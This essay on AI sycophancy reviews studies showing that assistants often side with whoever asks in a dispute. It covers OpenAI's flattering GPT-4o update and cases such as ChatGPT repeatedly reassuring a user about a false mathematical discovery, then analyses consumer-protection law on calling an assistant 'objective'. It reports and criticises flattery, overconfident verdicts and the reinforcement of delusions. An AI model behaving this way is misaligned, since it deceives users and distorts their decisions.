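An assistant may also argue one side when the user asks it to. A tenant who says "Write the strongest letter you can to my landlord" wants advocacy, while one who asks "Who is right?" wants a judgment. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) notes that attorneys are expected to take a partial view, so the main risk of giving a model a legal role is that it will selectively omit relevant law or facts. Even an assistant arguing for the tenant should privately warn them about a clause that will probably lose the case.

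It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot's advice is sycophantic or simply what the user asked for. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, attorney Bryan Rotella describes the head of a gaming company who hoped to avoid paying more than $250 million to a studio he had acquired. His lawyers warned that the plan would lead to lawsuits, but a chatbot gave him step-by-step instructions, and a Delaware court later found a breach of contract. Rotella treats this as sycophancy. It may have been, but nobody knows what the chatbot would have told the studio, and if the executive asked only for a plan, the chatbot did what he requested.

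An assistant can tell both the tenant and the landlord that the quarrel sounds exhausting without contradicting itself, because sympathy is separate from the verdict. Many tests of sycophancy blur this distinction by counting comforting or tactful language against the model. Human judgment of such language is also unreliable. When two people checked the automated scoring for Klem and Peters, they found that the answer had accepted the user's framing in 30% of the cases where they agreed with each other, while the scoring model found it in 52%. The two-sided verdicts are better evidence because they do not depend on a scoring model.

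*FIGS* (2026) tries to measure bias in judgment without penalising empathy. In one of its conversations, a user who suspected a relative of theft had changed the locks and warned several buyers about the relative. When the user asked for a plain verdict, Grok 4.6 replied, "It was proportionate." The missing goods then turned up under a cushion in the guest room, and Grok reversed its verdict and helped plan the apologies. The mistake was the first reply, which was more certain than the evidence allowed. Grok could have been just as kind to the frightened user while saying that nobody yet knew who had taken anything.

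### Why flattering advice looks objective

People often do not notice the bias in this kind of advice. In the *Science* experiments, participants frequently described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Rathje and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is understandable, because people who are confident they are right will expect a fair adviser to agree.

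Believing that an adviser is objective also seems to make its flattery more effective. In an experiment with 801 people published in *Science*, approval did more to convince participants that they were right, and to discourage them from making amends, when they considered the adviser objective. The researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it, so some other trait of the participants who held it might explain part of the effect. But the result is a reason to take seriously the marketing of assistants as impartial.

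Removing the compliments would probably not help much. Cheng and colleagues found that making replies warm or neutral in tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made the conversations enjoyable, while a one-sided presentation of facts made people's attitudes more extreme. A dry, professional assistant could therefore mislead its users as much as a gushing one, and they might trust it more.

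Users can even rate an assistant lower for being impartial. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. In a separate test, this version kept to the correct answer under pressure far more often than the ordinary model, and 82% of its final answers were right, compared with 60%. Yet participants gave it 3.7 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary model, and found it less respectful and less satisfying.

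That study cannot show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. In it, versions instructed to flatter scored no better than the ordinary model. A company may therefore gain little by making its assistant more sycophantic, but it risks lower ratings if it corrects the sycophancy.

### How training produces the bias

The usual explanation is that if the people who compare answers for a developer tend to prefer the one that takes their side, training on those ratings teaches the model to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in three sets of such comparisons. Among answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training on a very large number of comparisons could magnify it.

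Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. Models learn to imitate example conversations before they are trained on people's preferences. After the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

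The example conversations made a large difference to personal advice. One model's social sycophancy score rose from 41% to 77% at that stage, then fell slightly. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' taste for flattery.

Their evidence is good for the models they tested, but those models are small and lack the hundreds of millions of customers whose reactions a company can use in training. The example conversations may also reflect other people's preferences, since developers often generate such examples with existing chatbots. The scores did not include the test in which both sides of a dispute ask for a verdict. In commercial assistants, training on customers' approval probably adds to an existing tendency, and the clearest evidence comes from OpenAI.

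### What the makers knew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model conspicuously flattering. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The software developer Simon Willison called its first explanation "relatively thin" but praised the longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, for describing how OpenAI creates and tests its updates.

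In that account, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the tests it used to decide whether to release a model did not include one for sycophancy.

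The episode shows that by May 2025 OpenAI knew that user approval could push a model towards telling people what they wanted to hear, and that good ratings could conceal the problem. It does not show that the company wanted its model to flatter users. Other developers also had reason to know of these risks, as researchers at Anthropic had been publishing work on sycophancy since 2022.

Withdrawing the update did not solve the underlying problem either. The GPT-4o version that cleared both sides in 40% of disputes dated from November 2024, before the update. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it claimed to have minimised sycophancy. The one-word verdicts suggest that GPT-5 did improve, but in longer answers it still accepted both opposing parties' framing in 81% of the pairs, according to the automated scoring.

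Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which users asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The classifier assessed, for example, whether Claude showed a willingness to push back and whether its praise was proportionate to the merit of an idea.

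Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less flattering numbers. But a classifier that reads one conversation has only one person's account of the dispute, so it can miss a verdict that sounds balanced but would have gone the other way if the other person had asked. The 9% is therefore compatible with the 38% of disputes in which the Claude app cleared both sides. To measure stake-dependent advice, a company has to ask its own assistant the same question twice, once from each side, which takes little effort. Some partial remedies are also easy to apply. For example, a model becomes more critical when it has to begin its answer with the words "wait a minute" (Stanford, 2026).

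## Whether selling such an assistant as objective is actionable deception

No court appears to have decided whether a company deceives its customers by calling an assistant objective when the assistant favors whoever is asking. Under the ordinary Section 5 test, an express promise of impartiality between the parties would probably be deceptive, and a slogan such as "your thinking partner" probably would not. The word "objective" by itself falls between the two, and a case over it would depend mostly on how consumers understand it.

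### What makers promise and what they warn about

AI companies mostly advertise what their assistants can do. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and handles human resources issues for a family tamale business. Staff problems usually have two sides, but an advertisement that shows an assistant handling them promises competence without promising fairness to the employee.

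Statements about whose side an assistant takes are rarer, and some are much firmer than others.

| Statement | Type | What it promises about the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "Meet your thinking partner" | Tagline | Nothing definite, and a partner might even be loyal |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT's answers will "remain independent and unbiased" | Express promise, made when it introduced advertising | Possibly impartiality, though many readers will think only of advertisers |
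| OpenAI: GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% | Measured claim | Less siding with users, as far as OpenAI's test covers it |
| OpenAI's Model Spec: the assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user | Published behaviour policy | Impartiality, but as a goal |
| Anthropic's 2025 instructions to Claude: do not open a reply by praising the question | Published instruction | Fewer compliments, which need not affect the verdict |

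The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Its 2025 versions include a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", and the rule against changing stance describes stake-dependent advice almost exactly. But OpenAI says in the document that its models do not yet fully follow it, and few customers read it, so a regulator would struggle to build a case on it alone. It would be more useful as evidence of what OpenAI means when it calls ChatGPT unbiased elsewhere.

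The GPT-5 figures are easier to challenge as deceptive because they are factual claims about a product. OpenAI measured them with prompts designed to draw out sycophantic replies. Outside researchers, using a different test, found that GPT-5 cleared both sides of a quarrel in 22% of cases. Both results can be correct, but OpenAI's figures would give too favourable an impression to a customer who thinks that "sycophancy" includes taking the user's side.

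The companies are much more cautious in their terms of use. ICLE quotes OpenAI's statement that "[a]ccuracy will never reach 100%" and its advice to evaluate answers for accuracy and appropriateness. Anthropic warns that an answer may contain material errors even if it looks accurate, and tells users to confirm it independently. DeepSeek describes its answers as "for your reference only", and Google tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice.

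### One assistant, three advertisements

Suppose a company sells an assistant called Parley and tests it on 100 disputes. It runs each dispute twice with both parties' accounts in the prompt, changing only the label that shows which party is the user. In 56 disputes, Parley favours the same party whoever asks. In 40 it tells each party that they are right, and in 4 it tells each that they are wrong. The verdict depends on which party is the user in 44 disputes, and it leans heavily towards the user.

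| | "Your thinking partner" | "An objective opinion on any argument" | "The same verdict whichever side you are on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Probably none about impartiality | Express, but with several meanings | Express and specific |
| Is it false? | Nothing definite to disprove | Yes, if it means impartial between the parties | Yes, in 44 of 100 disputes |
| Reasonable reading | Helpful company while thinking | Probably impartiality, subject to a survey | The words mean what they say |
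| Material? | The FTC would need evidence | Presumably, since it describes the product's purpose | Presumed |

"Your thinking partner" is close to pure puffery, but the rest of the advertisement could make it more definite. If the advertisement shows two flatmates arguing over a deposit, consulting Parley and both accepting its ruling, the FTC could reasonably find an implied claim of impartiality from the advertisement alone, as it found implied claims about calcium in Kraft's advertisements.

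Without such a scene, the FTC might argue that the company's silence is deceptive because users assume that a verdict is impartial, but its own decision in *International Harvester* (1984) weighs against this argument. The case concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. The Commission declined to treat pure silence as deception because consumers have countless mistaken beliefs about products, and a seller does not create all of them. It instead found the silence unfair, a finding that requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh.

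Unfairness would be an awkward basis for a case about Parley. Most bad verdicts on domestic quarrels do no measurable harm, and ICLE argues that treating an inaccurate answer as the injury would conflict with the First Amendment. According to ICLE, the FTC took no position in its 2026 proposal on whether hidden steering is also unfair.

The dispute over "An objective opinion on any argument" is about what the phrase means. Some people may take it to mean only that a machine has no friends or grudges. Others will expect a fair opinion on the story they tell it, knowing that it has not heard the other person. A third group will expect the answer not to depend on which party they are. Parley's results contradict the claim on the third reading and make it hard to defend on the second, because the assistant was given both accounts and its answer still changed with the label. If the researchers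 had rewritten each story from the other person's viewpoint, as in the Reddit tests, the company could have answered that Parley fairly judged what it was told.

The promise of "the same verdict whichever side you are on" leaves much less room for argument. Occasional failures would probably not make it deceptive, but failures in 44 of 100 cases would. The company would also need evidence before publishing the claim, most obviously a paired test of the consumer app, since apps and developer versions of the same model can behave very differently. The claim should also say "on the same facts", since a different verdict may be correct when the two parties supply different facts.

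Materiality seems easy to show for an express claim about the main thing a product does. Parley's maker has one good argument against it, which is that customers may like being told they are right and not care about the bias, since people have rated an accurate, less agreeable assistant lower for trust and satisfaction. But people enjoy agreement mainly because they think it is sincere. Someone who enjoys Parley's support might well stop using it, or stop acting on its advice, on learning that the other party received the same support.

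### A survey that could prove the implied claim

The FTC would want a survey before suing over the word "objective". Researchers could recruit 600 adults who use AI assistants for personal advice or are considering it. Half would see the real advertisement, and the other half, the control group, would see it with "an objective opinion" changed to "a quick opinion".

The first question should be an open one about what the advertisement communicates about Parley's advice, because asking directly about bias would put the idea into people's heads. Respondents would then imagine that two people on opposite sides of a dispute each give Parley the same facts and ask it who is right. They would choose whether the advertisement suggests that both people would get the same verdict, that each would get a favourable one, or neither. They could also answer "don't know", and the order of the options would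 vary.

If 45% of those who saw "objective" choose the same verdict, compared with 15% of the control group, the word's effect is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. That would comfortably support an implied claim. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled even 10 or 15% of buyers.

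If the two figures were almost equal, the FTC would be back to the problem of silence.

A second experiment could test materiality. Half of a new group would read that Parley tells both sides they are right in 40 of 100 disputes, and the other half would read that it does so in 2 of 100. All participants would then say how much they would trust its advice and what they would pay for it. This is better than asking people directly whether bias matters to them, since nearly everyone will say yes.

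### A bias in the customer's favour

Lenders paid LendEDU, booking sites paid Trivago and issuers paid S&P, so in each case somebody other than the reader had an interest in the result. A flattering assistant favours its own customer, and nobody pays for the verdict. A defendant would surely stress this as the main difference from the earlier cases.

The difference may matter less than it first seems. Suppose a company sells faulty tape measures that always read slightly in favour of the person holding them. Two neighbours who disagree about a fence each buy one, and each finds that the other has taken a foot of garden. The company has no stake in the dispute, and both customers are pleased with their readings. If it advertised the tapes as accurate, it would still have made a false claim about something buyers care about.

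Section 5 does not require a hidden interest. IntelliVision gained nothing when its software misidentified people from some regions more often than others, and the FTC charged it anyway because it had promised zero bias. A hidden interest mainly makes a case easier to prove. LendEDU's emails about price showed what the company knew and made it obvious why borrowers would object. An investigator looking into Parley might find only training records and test scores that engineers interpreted differently.

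The absence of a payment also weakens some alternative theories. Under the CFPB's withdrawn circular, for example, the operator of a comparison tool abused users' trust when it steered them for its own benefit, but Parley steers its users towards what they already want to hear.

Still, the company may gain indirectly. According to the Miami Herald, Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and make paid subscriptions more likely. The sums could be large even if the effect on each person is tiny. If a service has 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and agreeable answers keep one in 200 from cancelling, the company keeps $1 million in monthly revenue it would otherwise lose.

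The evidence for this gain is mixed, and the experiment on GPT-5.4-mini suggests that it may come from leaving an existing bias alone rather than adding to it. Leaving a bias alone is harder to describe as a scheme, though a company that knows about the bias, profits from it and still advertises objectivity is unlikely to get much sympathy.

### Defect, tailoring or undisclosed steering

How a court classifies the bias could decide the case.

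AI companies tend to treat sycophancy as a defect. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update and has since worked to reduce the problem. As a side effect of training, sycophancy resembles the hallucinations that the FTC's 2026 proposal would exempt. This comparison helps a company much less if it claims its assistant is objective. Selling a product as free of a fault the company knows it has is ordinary deception, even if the fault is unintended, as it was in Workado's detector.

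A defendant might describe the behaviour as tailoring. People choose assistants that remember and adapt to them, and according to the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI marketed ChatGPT's memory as making it "more helpful as you chat". The FTC's proposal also allows for systems with several objectives. A user who asks for comfort, or for help writing a one-sided letter, has no grounds to complain about getting it.

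This argument works for tone and emphasis, and for advocacy that the user requested, but it is weak for verdicts. The answer to "Who is right?" should not depend on who asks, and the participants who called flattering models "fair" plainly did not realise that they were receiving a personalised service.

Calling the sycophancy undisclosed steering would fit the FTC's proposal, under which a hidden aim can be deceptive whatever the motive. Winning users' approval could be such an aim if a company trained an assistant to maximise it while telling customers that the assistant tried to give the best answer. But steering implies a deliberate design, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their small models was present before any training on people's preferences, so a regulator could not infer the aim from the behaviour. It would need a document showing, for instance, that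 managers chose a more agreeable version over a more impartial one because the impartial one scored lower with users.

On present evidence, "known defect" seems to describe most assistants best. It is also the safest basis for a claim, because the claimant must prove what the company promised and how the product behaves, but not why it behaves that way.

### How the defences would fare

Puffery is a good defence for slogans but a poor one for a promise that the assistant will give the same verdict whoever asks. The rulings on S&P's code and Yelp's filter suggest that whether it works for the word "objective" depends partly on whether the company uses the word alongside specifics, such as sycophancy scores.

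General warnings of error would help the seller answer a complaint that Parley got a point of law wrong, but they do not address bias. "Answers may be inaccurate" suggests random mistakes, some for the user and some against, whereas Parley's mostly favor the user. Users also cannot easily follow the advice to confirm the answer, because there is no reference book for whether someone owes a sister an apology, and asking Parley again will probably produce the same support.

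A useful warning would appear beside the verdict and read something like "Parley tends to agree with the person asking. Ask it again as the other person." That warning would directly contradict the claim that Parley is "objective," so the company would do better to drop the word.

Lack of intent is no defence under Section 5, but a company's state of mind can affect civil penalties under state law. Florida can collect a civil penalty for a wilful violation, which its statute defines as one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. After OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode in May 2025, any large developer would find it hard to say that it had no reason to check its assistant for sycophancy.

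The objection that advice has no single right answer is more serious. Sayyed's example, a question about a marriage, supports it convincingly for any single answer. But nobody has to decide who was at fault to compare two answers. If Parley, given the same facts, tells the wife that her husband was wrong and the husband that his wife was wrong, the verdicts contradict each other whichever is correct. Likewise, the neighbours can tell that their tapes are faulty without knowing where the boundary lies.

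Both spouses may be partly at fault, and an assistant that tells each of them "you both have a point" has not contradicted itself. A fair test must therefore ask for a choice but also allow "both" and "neither". A consistency test cannot detect an assistant that always favours tenants, since that assistant would be consistent. But the test fits the claim at issue, and even Sayyed's narrower rule would cover "The same verdict whichever side you are on", because the maker has stated that constraint.

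The constitutional objection is again weaker here because a regulator would compare an advertisement with a product's behaviour without preferring either verdict.

### What attorneys general and users have tried

State officials have gone furthest. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and other jurisdictions wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and ten other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025). They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval and attributed it to training on human feedback, which they said encourages models to match users' beliefs rather than produce "truthful, objective outputs". They warned that the companies might be violating laws on deceptive practices, defective products and the duty to warn.

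The letter requested 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026. It asked companies to test for harmful sycophancy before release, allow outside audits of their models, separate safety decisions from revenue, and notify users who had received harmful sycophantic answers. It also asked for a permanent warning on the screen where people type, which would reach far more users than a clause in the terms. It did not ask companies to test their assistants by presenting the same dispute from each side, so a company could comply with much of the letter and still not know how often its assistant contradicts itself.

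The attorneys general also described sycophancy in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They wrote that feedback can make models sycophantic in ways the developer did not intend, but they also called sycophancy a "dark pattern", which usually implies a design that serves the company. A court would want them to choose between these descriptions, at least if they sought penalties for deliberate conduct.

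Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, including negligence and several under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. In the deception count, Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, capable of complex tasks, having human characteristics and adequately tested, and of failing to warn about its dangers. That count does not allege that OpenAI falsely claimed ChatGPT was objective.

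Sycophancy appears in the Florida complaint mainly as a cause of danger, especially to teenagers and people with delusions. The state comes closest to the question of impartial advice when it alleges, among its counts on unfair practices, that ChatGPT "functions unreliably" while OpenAI represents it as reliable. One of its examples comes from a medical study in which two users described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. An assistant told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The inconsistency is alarming, but it doesn't show advice changing with a user's stake in the answer, because both users had the same interest in the right one.

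On 12 June New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena covers records on advertising, user engagement and sycophancy, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). These records could matter more than any complaint so far, since they might show whether the company measured side-taking and what it did with the results.

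Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act and Kansas on its Consumer Protection Act, while Nebraska adds a statute on the design of online services for children. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, told Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, that separate cases let each state use its own consumer fraud law, while Nebraska's attorney general wanted a local jury.

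These states make an argument that comes closer to stake-dependent advice. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of engineering ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. They still stress physical or psychological harm. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports OpenAI's reply that it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. A few teenagers could still be spending many hours on it with an average that low.

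California's attorney general followed in November with a suit against OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Kentucky has brought a similar case against Character Technologies, which runs chatbots that play characters, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes it as a template for other states.

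The states had good reasons to focus on safety. The law presumes that safety claims are material, and a jury will immediately understand that deaths and hospital stays are injuries. A user who lost a friend after ChatGPT took the user's side in a quarrel would be a much less compelling witness. But because the states chose safety, they might win completely without a court deciding what "objective" means.

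Among the dozens of private suits, Allan Brooks's comes close to the question of objectivity. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes Brooks as a Canadian entrepreneur who began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and other work. In 2025 he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The New York Times reported that Brooks asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real and that ChatGPT kept reassuring him, until Google's Gemini told him it almost certainly was not. Brooks had a large emotional stake in the answer, and ChatGPT flattered him when he repeatedly asked for an objective verdict.

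Brooks's suit is one of seven that combine product liability, negligence and consumer protection claims. A product liability claim does not require a false advertisement, which helps plaintiffs who never saw one. But it generally requires an injury, so it fits Brooks's case better than that of a tenant who paid for bad advice and lost an argument.

### Likely results in the EU, the UK and Australia

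European law would probably treat the plainest advertisements the same way and might favor a claimant more over the word "objective". Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a court or authority can require a trader to prove its factual claims, so Parley's maker could have to produce its tests. The directive also covers decisions other than buying. The European Commission's 2021 guidance includes the decision to continue using an online service, so the directive could apply to a free assistant that earns money from users' time and attention. However, the law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably observant, and a company would argue that such a person knows a chatbot has heard only one side.

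In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a consumer law case against DeepSeek for not telling users clearly enough that its answers could be invented. It later closed the case after the company promised better warnings. The case supports the idea that not disclosing a known weakness can mislead users, even if the company makes no boast about its product. But the case did not involve bias towards the user, and a warning about invented facts would not disclose that bias.

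The EU's AI Act adds little. It has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques since February 2025, but only where they distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tells both flatmates they are right about the washing-up falls well short of that threshold.

The legal test is similar in the United Kingdom. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 principles for the large models behind AI products, consumers should have the right information about risks and limitations. The principles are not binding and do not mention bias towards the user, but they would make it harder for a company to argue that nobody expected disclosure.

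Australia looks like the most promising jurisdiction for a claimant. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law has no separate materiality requirement, and the judges in the Trivago appeal thought that users expect an objective assessment from a computed result. The law also treats a statement about the future as misleading if the company lacks reasonable grounds for it, and the company must produce evidence that it had some. "Parley will give you an objective opinion" is arguably a statement about the future.

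However, a court may hesitate to extend the Trivago reasoning to quarrels, where people expect some sympathy, because Trivago's users were looking for cheap rooms. The Australian Treasury reviewed how the consumer law deals with AI and concluded in 2025 that the law was broadly adequate, so claimants will have to rely on these general rules.

### What a court could order

The FTC could bar a company from calling its assistant objective without evidence. It might also require the company to keep results from paired tests, much as the Workado order requires records of each type of error. But an order based on deception controls what the company says about the assistant, so Parley's maker could delete the word "objective" and leave the assistant as biased as before. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists, among the orders the state wants, one that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting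 ChatGPT as safe. That order would have the same limit, although other parts of the suit address ChatGPT's design.

Money is harder for the FTC to obtain. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had used for decades to sue directly in federal court allows injunctions but not refunds. The ruling removed the basis for a lower court's order that the operators of a payday lending business pay $1.27 billion. LendEDU settled for $350,000 a year earlier, when the FTC had more bargaining power because it could still threaten to seek such awards.

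The FTC can still seek money for consumers after ordinary deception, but it must win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC might succeed if Parley's maker had advertised that the assistant gave both sides the same verdict while the company's own files showed 44 contradictions. It would have much more trouble with a company that had called its assistant objective without ever testing it, even though that company also broke the law. A first violation of Section 5 itself carries no civil penalty.

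The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act may offer a way around this when an assistant is sold by subscription. It requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the material terms clearly before taking payment details, and a first violation can lead to penalties and refunds. In 2021 the FTC applied it to MoviePass, a cinema subscription service that had obstructed its heaviest users, on the theory that such limits were material terms. It is doubtful that a tendency to agree with customers is a "term" of a subscription, and the theory does not cover people who use an assistant for free.

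*AMG* does not restrict the states. Florida seeks restitution, the company's gains and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If each of the millions of users in the state counts as a violation, the theoretical maximum is tens of billions of dollars. As in the Trivago case, a maximum that large would give a judge little guidance.

A private plaintiff usually has to show that they lost money, and OpenAI's terms for American users have required arbitration of most disputes and ruled out class actions. Paying customers could claim that they were overcharged. If a survey showed that people who know about the bias would pay $18 a month instead of $20, a million subscribers would have lost a total of $2 million a month. Most users pay nothing, so their losses come from the decisions they made. A tenant who relied on Parley's answer that she was right and refused a reasonable settlement would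 have to prove that an impartial answer would have changed her mind.
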